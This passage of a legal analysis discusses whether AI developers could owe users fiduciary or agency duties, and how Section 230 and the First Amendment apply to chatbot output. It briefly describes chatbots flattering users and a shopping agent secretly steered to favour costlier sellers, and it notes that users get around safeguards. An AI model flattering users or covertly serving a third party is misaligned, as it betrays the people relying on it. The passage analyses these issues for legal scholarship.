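She proposes a narrow duty, at least to begin with. It would cover conversations that automated systems have flagged as dangerous, and the company's staff would have no access to other chats. She considers the OpenAI case relatively straightforward because a classifier flagged the chats and people then read them. On the facts alleged, this rule would give the Florida State plaintiffs little help, since nothing led anyone to look at Ikner's conversations.

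The limit could let a developer reduce its liability by flagging less. Lior expects courts to reject willful blindness when companies have clear evidence that their users are hurting people. *Tarasoff* offers some support, since it covers dangers that a therapist should have recognized as well as those he did. But if a court judged a developer by what a competent review team would have found, it would in effect require the developer to have such a team, and therefore to search everyone else's conversations.

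## Could developers be made fiduciaries of their users?

It is unclear whether the chatbot's developer owed a duty to the shopkeeper who asked about her lease, but a lawyer clearly would have. Lawyers are fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to act loyally and carefully for people who have placed trust in them. Some scholars want to give a similar status to companies that run online services and, more recently, to AI developers. Users would then not have to prove a relationship, because the law would declare one.

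### What a fiduciary owes

Trustees, company directors and guardians are fiduciaries. Balkin (2014), in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, describes a fiduciary as someone who manages something valuable, such as money, for another person, the beneficiary. He must manage it carefully (the duty of care) and must not use it against her or for his own gain (the duty of loyalty). If he holds her private information, he must also keep it confidential.

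The duty of loyalty demands more than the duty of care familiar from negligence law. A car maker has to build a safe car, but it can steer buyers toward its most profitable model. A fiduciary couldn't put its own profit first in this way. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, gives the example of a trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture she profits from. She breaches her duty even if the investment succeeds, because she had a personal stake in the decision. A negligence claim against her would fail because the trust lost nothing, but a court can make her give up her profit.

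### Could a court find the relationship already?

Some people become fiduciaries by taking a recognized position, such as trustee, and others because of how a particular relationship develops. In the typical case Lange describes, one party has discretion over interests central to the other's welfare, and the other relies on him and cannot protect herself. Power and dependence are not enough, since employers have power over their employees without being their fiduciaries. The powerful party must also have undertaken, openly or by implication, to act in the other's interest. This is a bigger commitment than the electric company's promise to maintain a streetlight, because it requires loyalty as well as care.

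Companies that sell to the public rarely commit to acting for their customers' benefit. In *Committee on Children's Television v. General Foods* (1983), families and consumer groups accused a cereal maker of using misleading advertisements to sell sugary products to children. The California Supreme Court let them sue for fraud but held that the company was not the children's fiduciary, because it had never undertaken to act for their benefit.

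Online services have also avoided fiduciary status so far. A post on the LPE Blog, a site about law and political economy, noted that no court had yet identified an "information fiduciary" under judge-made law. Erickson (2026) writes in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that chatbots currently have no fiduciary duty to their users.

Lange thinks the existing test already covers many AI assistants. A companion chatbot expresses concern for its user and encourages her to rely on it. On his view, a developer that designs it to do so has undertaken to act in her interest, and fiduciary law often enforces such undertakings even when a contract disclaims them. He would consider what the system is for, how much personal information it prompts users to share and how long people use it. A general-purpose assistant could qualify once someone has used it for months and given it custom instructions.

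The argument for a fiduciary duty is stronger for Character A.I. than for a chatbot that someone mostly asks for recipes. A companion chatbot may tell a child every night that it cares about him in particular, which cereal advertisements never did. A developer would reply that nobody at the company said this or meant it as a promise. Even if a court rejected that reply, its ruling would depend on one user's history with the chatbot, and the next user would have to prove her own. Most advocates of fiduciary duties for technology companies therefore seek legislation instead.

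### Balkin's proposal

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, introduced the idea of an information fiduciary in a 2014 post and developed it in a law review article, *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). People have to trust online companies with sensitive information, much as they trust doctors, lawyers and accountants. But their only protection is what a company promises in its terms of service, which it can usually rewrite. If the company were a fiduciary, it could not use their information against them, even if it had never promised not to.

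Balkin also thinks this approach can survive the First Amendment, which companies invoke against limits on what they do with data. A lawyer has no constitutional right to publish a client's secret, though a stranger who learned it might, because the lawyer learned it in a relationship of trust. Balkin argues that the same reasoning can cover new relationships. Some professions took on fiduciary duties long after the First Amendment was adopted in 1791, so he would ask whether people depend on a service much as they depend on those professions, however old the business is.

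He would adjust the duties to the service a company provides and the dependence it encourages, so Facebook would not have the same duties as a pediatrician. He also accepts that trade secrets may limit what a company must disclose. Roughly, a company must not win people's trust in order to exploit it, but it need not look after their general welfare. By this measure, the developer of a chatbot that asks about a user's symptoms and remembers the answers should owe more than a social network does.

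Balkin also thinks that a company that shares personal information should have to make the recipient accept the same duties. This could help people who use a model through another company's product. When the house-cleaning app passes the tenant's messages to the model's developer, the developer would owe him confidentiality and loyalty over those messages, although he may never have heard of the developer. It would probably not owe him $900 for the bad advice about the drain, since the duty concerns how it uses his information, not the quality of the answer.

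Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, applied the idea to digital assistants in a Harvard Business Review essay, *How to Exercise the Power You Didn't Ask For* (2018). Search companies could once blame the web for a bad result, but an assistant that gives one answer, such as which taxi service to use, chooses for the user, and a sponsor may have paid for that choice. His clearest example is a navigation app that picks a "best route" past a particular Burger King because it earns a commission if the driver eats there. A fiduciary duty would still allow dog food advertisements aimed at dog owners, but not payday loan promotions aimed at people in financial distress.

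Zittrain and Balkin would prefer companies to accept fiduciary status voluntarily. Federal law could free those that did from some state requirements, and a public body could rule on doubtful practices in advance, as the IRS does for taxpayers. This would make the duties easier to enact and to comply with. But companies that profit most from disloyalty would have the least reason to volunteer, and users might lose state-law protection. For users of AI developers, which now face most of their lawsuits under state law, that loss could outweigh the benefit.

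### Khan and Pozen's objections

The best-known critics are Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), they agree with Balkin that the power of online platforms calls for legal intervention, but doubt that fiduciary duties are the right kind.

Their first objection is that many large technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe fiduciary duties to the company and its stockholders. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Pozen quoted a Delaware court's statement that directors must, within the limits of the law, "treat stockholder welfare as the only end". He concluded that directors would put stockholders' interests ahead of users' whenever the law gave them a choice.

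Tuch (2021), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, answers that directors must also obey the law, so if a statute required loyalty to users, they would have to comply even at stockholders' expense. Goldman Sachs and BlackRock already act as fiduciaries for customers while their directors owe duties to stockholders. This largely refutes the claim that the two duties are legally incompatible. But Pozen's practical point remains, because a vague duty to users leaves directors many choices. The objection may be weaker against OpenAI and Anthropic because they are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as stockholders' interests. Those companies still need investors, though.

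Khan and Pozen also argue that the conflict of interest is too deep, and that a fiduciary with such divided interests "teeters on the edge of contradiction". A doctor may sometimes profit from unnecessary treatment, but she can still run an honest practice. A social network that sells advertising earns more when people spend more time on it and reveal more about themselves, so the conflict is built into its business.

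Tuch replies that the temptation to exploit people is the usual reason for imposing fiduciary duties, so it can't also be a reason against them, and that it might be good if strict duties forced companies to change how they make money. Both sides seem to agree that real loyalty would be expensive. A mild duty would be easier to enact but would change little, and Khan and Pozen suspect that lawmakers would choose it. In a blog post, *Balkanization on Balkinization* (2019), Pozen observed that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had made supportive comments about the fiduciary idea.

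The proposal is also vague. The duties Balkin proposes vary with the service and how much users depend on it, so it is difficult to know in advance what they forbid. Daniel Solove, who suggested fiduciary duties for data collectors in 2004, writes on his TeachPrivacy blog that the critics take the concept too literally. He may be right that the concept can guide legislation without copying trust law in detail, but a company that risks a lawsuit needs to know which details apply.

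Finally, Khan and Pozen fear that fiduciary duties would "cannibalize rather than complement" stronger reforms. Khan has argued for separating large platforms from their other businesses, much as Congress separated commercial and investment banks in the 1930s. Balkin responded to the critics in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), restating his case that the duties rest on people's vulnerability to companies that can predict and influence what they do. He regards the duties as compatible with competition law and other regulation. Congress has since enacted neither kind of reform, so nobody has been able to test whether one displaces the other.

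In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, Richards and Hartzog (2022) focus on loyalty, the duty they consider most important. They would forbid companies to design digital tools or process data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. They would add more specific rules for common situations and, in some cases, presume disloyalty unless the company could show otherwise. This approach avoids some disputes over whether a technology company is really like a doctor. It also suits chatbots better than Balkin's original proposal because it covers the design of the tool as well as the use of personal data, and a chatbot can flatter someone without having any personal data about them.

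### The bills

Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii introduced the first major federal bill based on these ideas, the Data Care Act, in December 2018. It would have imposed duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality on online services. The duty of loyalty was narrow and would have barred a company from using identifying data to benefit itself at a user's expense only if the use would foreseeably cause material physical or financial harm, or would be unexpected and highly offensive to a reasonable user. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, and Schatz's later versions have not become law.

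The New York Privacy Act, a much stronger state bill from 2019, would have required companies to act in consumers' best interests without regard to their own, and to put their duty to consumers above any duty to shareholders. That directly answered Khan and Pozen's first objection, but the bill did not pass.

At least one state bill applies the idea specifically to chatbots. North Carolina's Senate Bill 624, introduced in 2025, would impose a "Duty of Loyalty", according to *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker of state legislation from the advocacy group Public Citizen. In mid-2026 the tracker still listed the bill as introduced but not enacted. Many of the other bills on the list aim more narrowly to protect minors. Several of those failed in 2026, while Nebraska enacted one.

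These results suggest that legislators find it easier to forbid particular practices than to require loyalty in general. A rule that a chatbot must not pretend to be human to a 12-year-old is simple to explain and enforce, whereas a duty to serve every user's best interests could affect almost everything a developer does.

### What would loyalty forbid a chatbot to do?

Hidden advertising is the easiest case. Erickson imagines a small-business owner who asks a chatbot about loans when payday lenders have funded its developer. A loyal developer would have to disclose the funding or have the chatbot decline to advise. He would also have Grok remind users who ask about Elon Musk that its answers are unlikely to be neutral, because Musk owns the company that makes it. Disclosure may not be enough, since people who trust an assistant may ignore a line of text at the top of its answer.

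Flattery is harder, because it has more than one cause. Developers train models partly on ratings from people, who tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Lange notes that this makes models flatter users whether or not the developer profits from it. He would therefore look at what the developer was trying to maximize. Loyalty requires training on signals that an answer helped the user. Training on user satisfaction is at first a question of competence, since people can be satisfied with bad advice. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows this and does nothing because a correction would reduce use. Training on a measure tied to retention or revenue is a direct conflict of interest.

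In the ChatGPT suits, the families must prove that the chatbot's tendency to agree with users caused a death or injury. Under Lange's account, a user who suffered no harm could object that the developer had tuned the chatbot to keep her talking, just as the beneficiary could object to the trustee's successful investment. This would let users challenge a practice before anyone was hurt. But millions of people who had lost nothing could also sue, so a legislature might prefer to leave enforcement to a regulator.

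Lange borrows a three-step rule from fiduciary law. The developer must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it can't, it must keep the conflict from influencing its decisions, for example by separating the staff responsible for growth from those who design the chatbot's behavior, keeping records of design decisions and allowing independent reviews. If that also fails, it must stop the conflicted activity. He doubts that separating staff would be enough for many commercial assistants, because the engagement measure is closely tied to what training maximizes. It is hard for outsiders to tell how many developers this would affect, since developers rarely disclose how much weight they give retention in training.

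A general duty to serve users' best interests also requires someone to decide what those interests are. Erickson would let a chatbot discuss vaping with an adult while warning of the risks, and would have it refuse to give advice on self-harm. Few people would object to either rule, but many requests fall between these two cases.

Lange describes a developer that decides its users would benefit from an assistant that challenges them more often. The developer expects to lose business, announces the change in advance and explains its reasons. Lange thinks it still breaches a duty of good faith, because users who had settled into working with the old version never authorized the developer to impose its view of what is good for them. But he also thinks that an assistant that flatters its users is not being candid with them. A developer that finds its chatbot too agreeable therefore risks a breach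 whether or not it corrects the problem.

He allows changes that the law requires or that protect people from abuse, and for other changes he suggests letting users choose their settings where possible. Letting users choose works for someone who wants a cheerful writing assistant, but it works badly for a man who believes his mother is plotting against him, because he is likely to choose the version that agrees with him.

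The duty of care raises a similar problem. Lange argues that a developer must look for harm that builds up over months and that users can't see for themselves, such as growing dependence or delusions, and that choosing not to look is itself a breach. This answers the worry that a developer could reduce its liability by monitoring less. But Lange acknowledges that monitoring also gives the developer more power over its users. A duty of confidentiality would limit what the developer could do with the results, and a legislature would have to say how the two duties fit together.

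### Agents that buy and sell

An AI agent acts for its user, so agency law seems an obvious source of rules. It covers relationships in which one person, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under her control. Estate agents and company officers, for example, are agents and owe their principals fiduciary duties. Kolt (2025) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* only a person or an organization can be an agent. An AI system is neither, so it cannot owe these duties itself, and they would have to fall on a company.

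Kolt still finds the rules useful as a guide to what a loyal AI agent would do. A human agent must not take a personal benefit from the principal's transactions, help the other side, compete with the principal, or use her confidential information for anyone else. Suppose a woman tells an AI shopping agent to find a used camera for no more than $400. The company running the agent would break these rules if it took a secret commission from one shop or told the shop her limit.

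Loyalty also fills gaps in instructions. Kolt discusses a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user can't list everything the agent should avoid. A human agent would have to interpret the instruction reasonably, in light of what she would want, and couldn't exploit its gaps for his own benefit.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a less obvious breach. A platform secretly instructs its shopping agent to favor certain sellers, even when they charge more. The user gets the item she asked for and may never notice, but she doesn't get the full benefit of having someone act for her, which agency law treats as a harm.

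This is one of the easier kinds of disloyalty to prove, because the instruction is in writing and a court can order the company to produce it. If the preference came from training, there may be no such document. Kolt suggests adapting Richards and Hartzog's presumption of disloyalty, so that the company would have to justify the agent's choices. That would help the user, who sees only the result.

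Lange thinks the duty should fall on whichever company controls the relevant decision. In the hidden-instructions case, the platform wrote the instruction, so the platform was disloyal, and the developer of the underlying model would be responsible only for preferences it had built in itself. He leaves open what happens when people download a model and run it themselves, since its developer may then control nothing that affects them.

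Developers with many users often serve people whose interests conflict, a problem that human agents can usually avoid. Suppose the shopkeeper's landlord asks the same chatbot how to hold her to the lease. A law firm could not normally advise both sides of that dispute, but a popular chatbot must do so constantly. Kolt raises the same difficulty for two AI agents from one company that negotiate with each other. Getting every user's informed consent would be impractical. A more realistic rule would let the developer serve both sides if it kept their information separate and favored neither. Trustees with several beneficiaries already have a similar duty to be impartial.

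Kolt also warns against expecting too much from loyalty. When human agents betray their principals, it is mostly out of self-interest, while AI agents often fail because they lack the competence for an unfamiliar task. He sees defining loyalty precisely enough for a machine to follow as much the same problem as AI alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. A law can require loyalty before engineers have solved that problem, but it can realistically hold the company only to reasonable efforts and to the conflicts of interest it controls.

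### People outside the relationship

Fiduciary duties would help the shopkeeper a lot, because making her chatbot's developer her fiduciary would create the relationship that a claim for purely economic loss requires. These duties would not directly help the neighbor whose lungs were scarred by the tenant's drain cleaner, or Suzanne Adams, whose son was the one using ChatGPT. Nor would they directly help the woman who bought a used camera that a shop's agent had described as new, because the agent was working for the shop.

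Under section 7.02 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an agent who breaches a duty to his principal is not liable to an outsider for that reason alone. The outsider has to show that the agent breached a duty he owed to her, so she must still rely on the general duty of care.

Loyalty to users can even make outsiders worse off. In the camera sale, the agent that lied was serving the shop's immediate interest in making money. Kolt notes that an agent pursuing one user's goals may harm others, for example by charging some customers unfair prices. He therefore thinks developers should design agents to respect a wider range of interests than the user's. Balkin makes a related argument about social media companies, which have so many users that acting for all of them may amount to acting for the public. That is a reasonable guide for a company's policies, but it doesn't give any particular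 stranger a right to sue.

Fiduciary status might help some strangers indirectly. In *Tarasoff*, the therapists' relationship with their patient gave them a duty to the woman he killed, whom they had never met. If a statute declared a similar relationship between developers and users, the Tumbler Ridge families could argue that it was the special relationship their claim needs. That argument might well fail, because courts have not extended the *Tarasoff* duty to fiduciaries in general. An accountant, for example, is not ordinarily liable for failing to warn someone his client wants to hurt.

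A duty to keep users' information confidential would conflict with protecting other people from those users. Erickson would bar a fiduciary chatbot company from disclosing users' information without permission, except in extraordinary circumstances such as criminal investigations. Balkin suggests that the government might need a warrant to get sensitive data from an information fiduciary. Neither rule clearly covers a company that wants to report a user before any investigation has begun. A legislature that made developers fiduciaries would therefore have to decide separately whether they may, or must, call the police about someone like Jesse Van Rootselaar.

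## Do Section 230 or the First Amendment prevent a duty?

Even if OpenAI owed the Tumbler Ridge victims a duty of care under tort law, it might still defeat their claims under Section 230 or the First Amendment. Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The First Amendment limits the damages courts can award for speech. A developer can raise either defense against a user, a deployer or a stranger, because neither depends on the relationship between the parties.

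### Where the duty comes from

The main clause of Section 230, subsection (c)(1), forbids treating a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". Brown (2026), in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, gives an example: if she defames someone on Facebook, she is responsible and Meta is not. Subsection (f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. The words "in part" matter a lot for AI because they mean one statement can have two providers, so a company that helped to write it can't rely on the statute just because a user helped too.

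The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, turned this text into a three-part test in *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009). Section 230 blocks a claim if the defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service, the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and the information came from someone else. Judges ask whether the duty the defendant allegedly broke comes from its role as a publisher, so plaintiffs can't avoid Section 230 by calling a claim negligence instead of defamation.

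In Barnes's own case, over the fake profiles that Yahoo left up, the court held that deciding whether to remove posts is what publishers do. A duty to do it carefully was therefore a publisher's duty, and Section 230 blocked her claim that Yahoo had carried out its undertaking carelessly. Her claim over the broken promise survived because that duty came from Yahoo's own commitment. The distinction can be a fine one, since both duties would have required Yahoo to take the profiles down.

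The plaintiff in *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016) had a profile on Model Mayhem, a networking site for models. Two men lured her to a fake audition, drugged her, raped her and filmed it. She alleged that the site's owner already knew the men were using it to find victims and had warned nobody. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not block her claim, because the owner could have warned users without removing or editing anyone's posts. It did not decide whether the owner had a duty to warn her under California law. Three years later, in *Dyroff*, the same court held that a site owed its user no duty to warn him about a drug dealer.

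*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) involved a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed on a photo or video. Three young men in Wisconsin died when their car hit a tree at about 113 miles an hour, shortly after one of them had opened the filter. Parents of two of them alleged that many users expected Snapchat to reward anyone who recorded a speed above 100, and that Snap knew this. The court held that Section 230 did not bar the suit, because a manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product has nothing to do with publishing, and Snap had built the filter itself.

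The most recent of these Ninth Circuit decisions, *Calise v. Meta* (2024), concerned scam advertisements on Facebook. The court considered both where the alleged duty came from and what it would require the company to do. If a company could meet the duty only by monitoring other people's content, Section 230 can block the claim regardless of where the duty comes from. The users' negligence claim failed, but their contract claim could proceed because Meta had promised in its terms to act against harmful content.

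Under *Calise*, some versions of the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs' claim are more likely to survive Section 230 than others. A general duty to search every user's messages for threats would look like a duty to monitor other people's content, while a duty to call the police about messages that staff had already read would be closer to the duty to warn in *Internet Brands*. OpenAI would also have to explain why holding a chat that no other user could read counts as publishing.

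### Design features and recommended videos

Courts disagree more about software that chooses which posts people see. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died trying the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out, after TikTok's algorithm recommended a video of it to her. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia let her mother's suit continue. It relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court had treated a platform's selection of posts as its own expression. If recommending the video was TikTok's own speech, the judges reasoned, Section 230 did not protect it.

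A New York appeals court rejected that reasoning in *Patterson v. Meta* (2025). According to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), the judges thought recommending content was an ordinary editorial function and feared effectively unlimited liability for other people's posts.

Massachusetts sued Meta, alleging that Instagram's features addict young users. Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026) reports that the state's highest court let the suit continue on April 10 because the alleged harm came from the way Meta designed the platform rather than from the information on it. The law professor Eric Goldman (2026) titled his post on the ruling *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230*.

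Goldman had already objected to this kind of reasoning in his post on *Garcia*, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He thinks the line between an app's design and its content is illusory, because nobody can describe a defect in an app without describing what the app does. This is a good objection to claims about endless feeds, since an empty feed would not addict anyone. Meta made much the same argument against the Los Angeles verdict, saying K.G.M. had been addicted to other people's content and not to its platform (Varona (2026), in *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). The objection is weaker against claims about Snap's speed filter, which was dangerous even without other people's posts.

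A company that loses a Section 230 argument before trial may now have to wait years to appeal. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed appeals by Meta and TikTok in the federal social media litigation. The court reasoned that the statute "merely provides a defense to liability—not immunity from suit" (quoted in MLex, *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity*, 2026). The judges did not decide whether the defense would succeed (EPIC, *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses*, 2026). In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Cope (2026) objects on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that platforms will have to fight long and expensive cases before they can appeal. An AI developer sued in a federal court in California would have to do the same.

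### Who provides a chatbot's answer?

Unlike a lie that a user writes and posts on Facebook, a chatbot's answer has no obvious author other than the developer's model. If the developer is even partly responsible for creating the answer, subsection (f)(3) defines the developer as a provider of that answer, and Section 230 does not apply.

Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this view in February 2023, at the Supreme Court's oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations of terrorist videos. He observed that AI can generate poetry and polemics, which goes beyond choosing or digesting existing content, and assumed that Section 230 does not protect it. The Court later decided the case without interpreting the statute. Brown reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, took the same position that year.

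The usual test for shared authorship comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The site required people looking for a roommate to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children by choosing from menus. The Ninth Circuit held that the site had materially contributed to discriminatory listings and lost its Section 230 protection for them, but kept it for a blank box where users could write whatever they liked. A chatbot contributes far more than a menu because it composes the sentences.

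Baughman (2026), in *Defamation by chatbot*, applies this to the Minnesota solar company's suit against Google. The company alleges that the false claim about it appeared nowhere on the internet until Google's AI Overview produced it, and that the pages cited as sources did not contain it. The law professor Eugene Volokh has pointed out that all human speech rearranges words and patterns the speaker has encountered before, and that this does not excuse a person who arranges them into a lie. The same reasoning answers an argument developers may make, that a model only rearranges what other people wrote.

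Volokh also warns that protecting chatbots would leave victims with nobody to sue. Under Section 230, the victim of a defamatory post can at least sue the person who wrote it. But a chatbot isn't a legal person, and a user who asked an innocent question has done nothing wrong.

The arguments for some protection are strongest when someone else supplied the harmful content. If a user asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in a letter that falsely accuses her neighbor of theft, the accusation is hers. The same is true, to a lesser degree, if she gets around a developer's safeguards to make the model write the accusation. Goldman has suggested that the law might treat the model and the user as something like co-authors. But the statute treats anyone responsible "in part" for content as a provider of it, so shared authorship would not protect the developer unless its share was trivial.

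Jess Miers, another law professor, has changed her emphasis on this point. When she worked for a technology trade group, according to GZERO Media, she argued that chatbot output depends "entirely" on what users ask for, so users should bear the liability. More recently she told Brown that chatbots express their developers' own editorial choices, which makes the developers at least partial creators and puts them outside Section 230. She now expects that AI will eventually need its own immunity. The developer's control over a model's behavior, which the plaintiffs in the ChatGPT suits cite to establish a duty, is therefore also a reason to deny the developer Section 230's protection.

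There is also a case for Section 230 protection when a chatbot searches the web and accurately quotes a newspaper, because the newspaper provided the quoted words and the developer displays them much as a search engine would. If the model instead summarizes the article and adds an accusation the newspaper never made, the developer is the only possible source of that accusation. Some answers will contain both kinds of text, and a judge might have to go through them line by line.

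Brown also argues that denying protection in every case could drive out smaller companies, which can't afford to find out in court which answers the law protects. This supports her recommendation that courts decide case by case, but it doesn't show that the existing statute covers a model's answers. If judges need a trial to work out who wrote what, the defense would do little to help a small developer, which would have to pay for the trial before learning whether it had won.

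Section 230 could also protect deployers. The firm that made the house-cleaning app did not write the advice about bleach, so it could argue that it only displayed information from another provider, the model's developer. The argument would be weaker if the firm's own instructions had shaped the answer. If the argument succeeded, the neighbor with the scarred lungs might have only the developer to sue, which would make the developer's duty to strangers more important. GZERO Media notes that courts will have to decide whether companies that use other firms' models get protection.

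### What courts have decided so far

No court appears to have ruled on whether Section 230 covers what a general-purpose chatbot writes. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (August 2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, still described Section 230's application to generative AI as a question new to the courts. The court decided *Walters* under ordinary defamation law, and the defendants in *Garcia* relied on the First Amendment rather than Section 230.

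The closest rulings concern tools that help advertisers write ads. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), federal judges in northern California refused to dismiss claims over scam ads that Meta's software had allegedly helped to create. According to Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, the *Bouck* plaintiffs argued that some text and images were Meta's own creation because its algorithm had chosen them with only "inspiration from the scammers". The lawyers call the judge's acceptance of that theory unprecedented. The ruling decided only a motion to dismiss and does not bind other judges. Another judge in the same court held in *Ryan v. X* (2024) that a platform does not lose its protection by using AI to moderate posts.

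These cases are encouraging for people harmed by chatbots, because the scammers had at least asked for a deceptive advertisement. The patient who asked the app about her painkiller wanted the correct dose, and only the model's developer and perhaps the clinic contributed to the wrong one.

OpenAI listed Section 230 among its defenses in its November 2025 answer to the Raine suit, but the judge's stay has prevented a ruling on it. The defense is in some tension with what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said earlier. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Dick Durbin reminded Altman that he had agreed on a podcast that the statute did not apply to generative AI. Altman answered that he did not yet know the right approach and that a new technology needed a new framework, according to the transcript in Marcus's *Maybe Section 230 doesn't shield AI companies from liability, after all*.

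OpenAI has also described ChatGPT as a "software based service" in the coordinated California suits, according to the National Law Review. That description fits Section 230's term "interactive computer service" and helps OpenAI argue that ChatGPT is not a product. In the Florida State University case, Joshi's lawyers anticipated a Section 230 defense in their complaint and argued that the chatbot itself generates the material at issue (Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT*).

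### The same question without Section 230

In Germany, which has no equivalent of Section 230, Google has made its fullest public argument that it is only an intermediary for AI answers. European law generally protects companies that host other people's content only until they know it is illegal, and it lets courts order them to stop an infringement. On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich held that the summaries in Google's AI Overviews are Google's own content, not mere search results (LG München I, 2026).

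When someone searched for a Munich publisher's name together with the German word for a fraud scheme, Google's summary said that the publisher was known for disreputable practices. It described subscription traps and bills for calls that never took place. According to PPC Land, which covers online advertising, some of the claims linked the publisher to other companies in ways that none of the cited pages did. The publisher's lawyers complained to Google on February 2, and a search eight days later still produced much the same answer.

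Google argued that it was only aggregating information from others, that it deserved the protection European law gives to hosts, and that at most it should have to remove obviously illegal material after a complaint. The judges rejected each argument, noting that Google alone controls the algorithms that write the summaries. German courts have treated search engines leniently because people need them to use the internet, but nobody needs a summary on top of the results. The judges also saw the gap that worries Volokh, because the publisher could not sue the cited websites for a claim they had never made.

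Labeling the summary as AI-generated did not help Google. The Munich court reasoned that many people read only the summary, much as some people read only a newspaper's front page, and have no reason to check every link. OpenAI's warnings counted in its favor in *Walters*, but the only reader in that case was unusually well informed, while the Munich court was considering the general public.

The ruling is an interim injunction with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, and Google said it would appeal (Connor, for the broadcaster DW). It is good evidence of how judges may answer the question of authorship, and Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, hopes American courts will follow it. But it is weak evidence about the duty of care, because a German court can order someone to stop spreading a falsehood without finding that they were careless. The publisher did not have to prove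 negligence to get the injunction. To get damages for lost sales, the publisher would ordinarily have to show that Google was at fault.

### Is the output protected speech?

A developer that accepts authorship of its model's answers loses Section 230's protection but has a stronger First Amendment defense, since the answers are then arguably its own speech. The First Amendment restricts government, but the Supreme Court held in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) that it also applies to private lawsuits, because a court that awards damages is using government power.

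Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, thinks that if the First Amendment protects chatbot output, most tort claims against developers, including negligence, will fail unless plaintiffs can meet the test for incitement. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the speaker must intend to produce imminent lawless action, and the speech must be likely to produce it. Negligence plaintiffs allege carelessness, so they could almost never meet this test. In *Herceg v. Hustler* (1987), a 14-year-old boy died after trying a dangerous sexual practice that a magazine had described. A jury found for his family, but a federal appeals court overturned the verdict because the article had not incited him.

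Character Technologies made a broad version of this argument in *Garcia*, relying on its users' right to receive what the chatbots wrote rather than its own right to speak. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida accepted that the company could assert this right for its users, comparing the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to defend its customers' right to equal treatment. But Judge Conway said she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage".

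Conway thought the defendants had offered analogies, such as characters in video games, without explaining what made a chatbot similar. Courts had protected games because they communicate ideas. She also drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*. Barrett suggested that an algorithm expresses a human choice when it carries out a company's decision to exclude certain views, but that it may not if the company leaves the decision to an AI model. Conway thought Character A.I.'s output looked more like the second case.

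Goldman finds this baffling, because in his view words strung together are speech by definition, and the only sensible question for a court is who the speaker is. He suspects that the company emphasized its listeners to avoid saying who the speaker was. If it had called itself the publisher, plaintiffs in a defamation suit could have used that against it.

Several scholars think listeners' interests are enough for the First Amendment to cover AI output. Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that a model has no rights of its own, but that restricting its output can still violate the rights of people who want to read it. Jane Bambauer argued in *Is Data Speech?* (2014) that the First Amendment protects people's ability to gather information and learn from it. Calvert agrees that the amendment covers chatbot output. In *AI and the First Amendment*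 (2026), Barthold makes the political argument that without this protection, the government could decide what answers AI may give.

If AI output had no protection at all, a state could punish a developer because its chatbot criticized the governor. But that doesn't mean every careless answer deserves the protection given to political speech. A reader has little interest in being told the wrong dose of a painkiller. Even Goldman, who is critical of these lawsuits, says he is uncomfortable celebrating a listener's right to receive messages when the listener was allegedly addicted to them and used them to harm himself.

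Calvert's conclusion is also too broad as a description of existing law. Doctors and lawyers are liable for careless advice, even though advice consists of words. In *Weirum*, the radio station that sent teenagers racing across Los Angeles argued that the First Amendment protected its broadcasts. The California Supreme Court replied that the amendment does not excuse physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act". In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a federal appeals court let a murder victim's family sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which the murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the ruling, that it intended to help criminals, so the decision is weaker support for a claim against a developer that was only careless.

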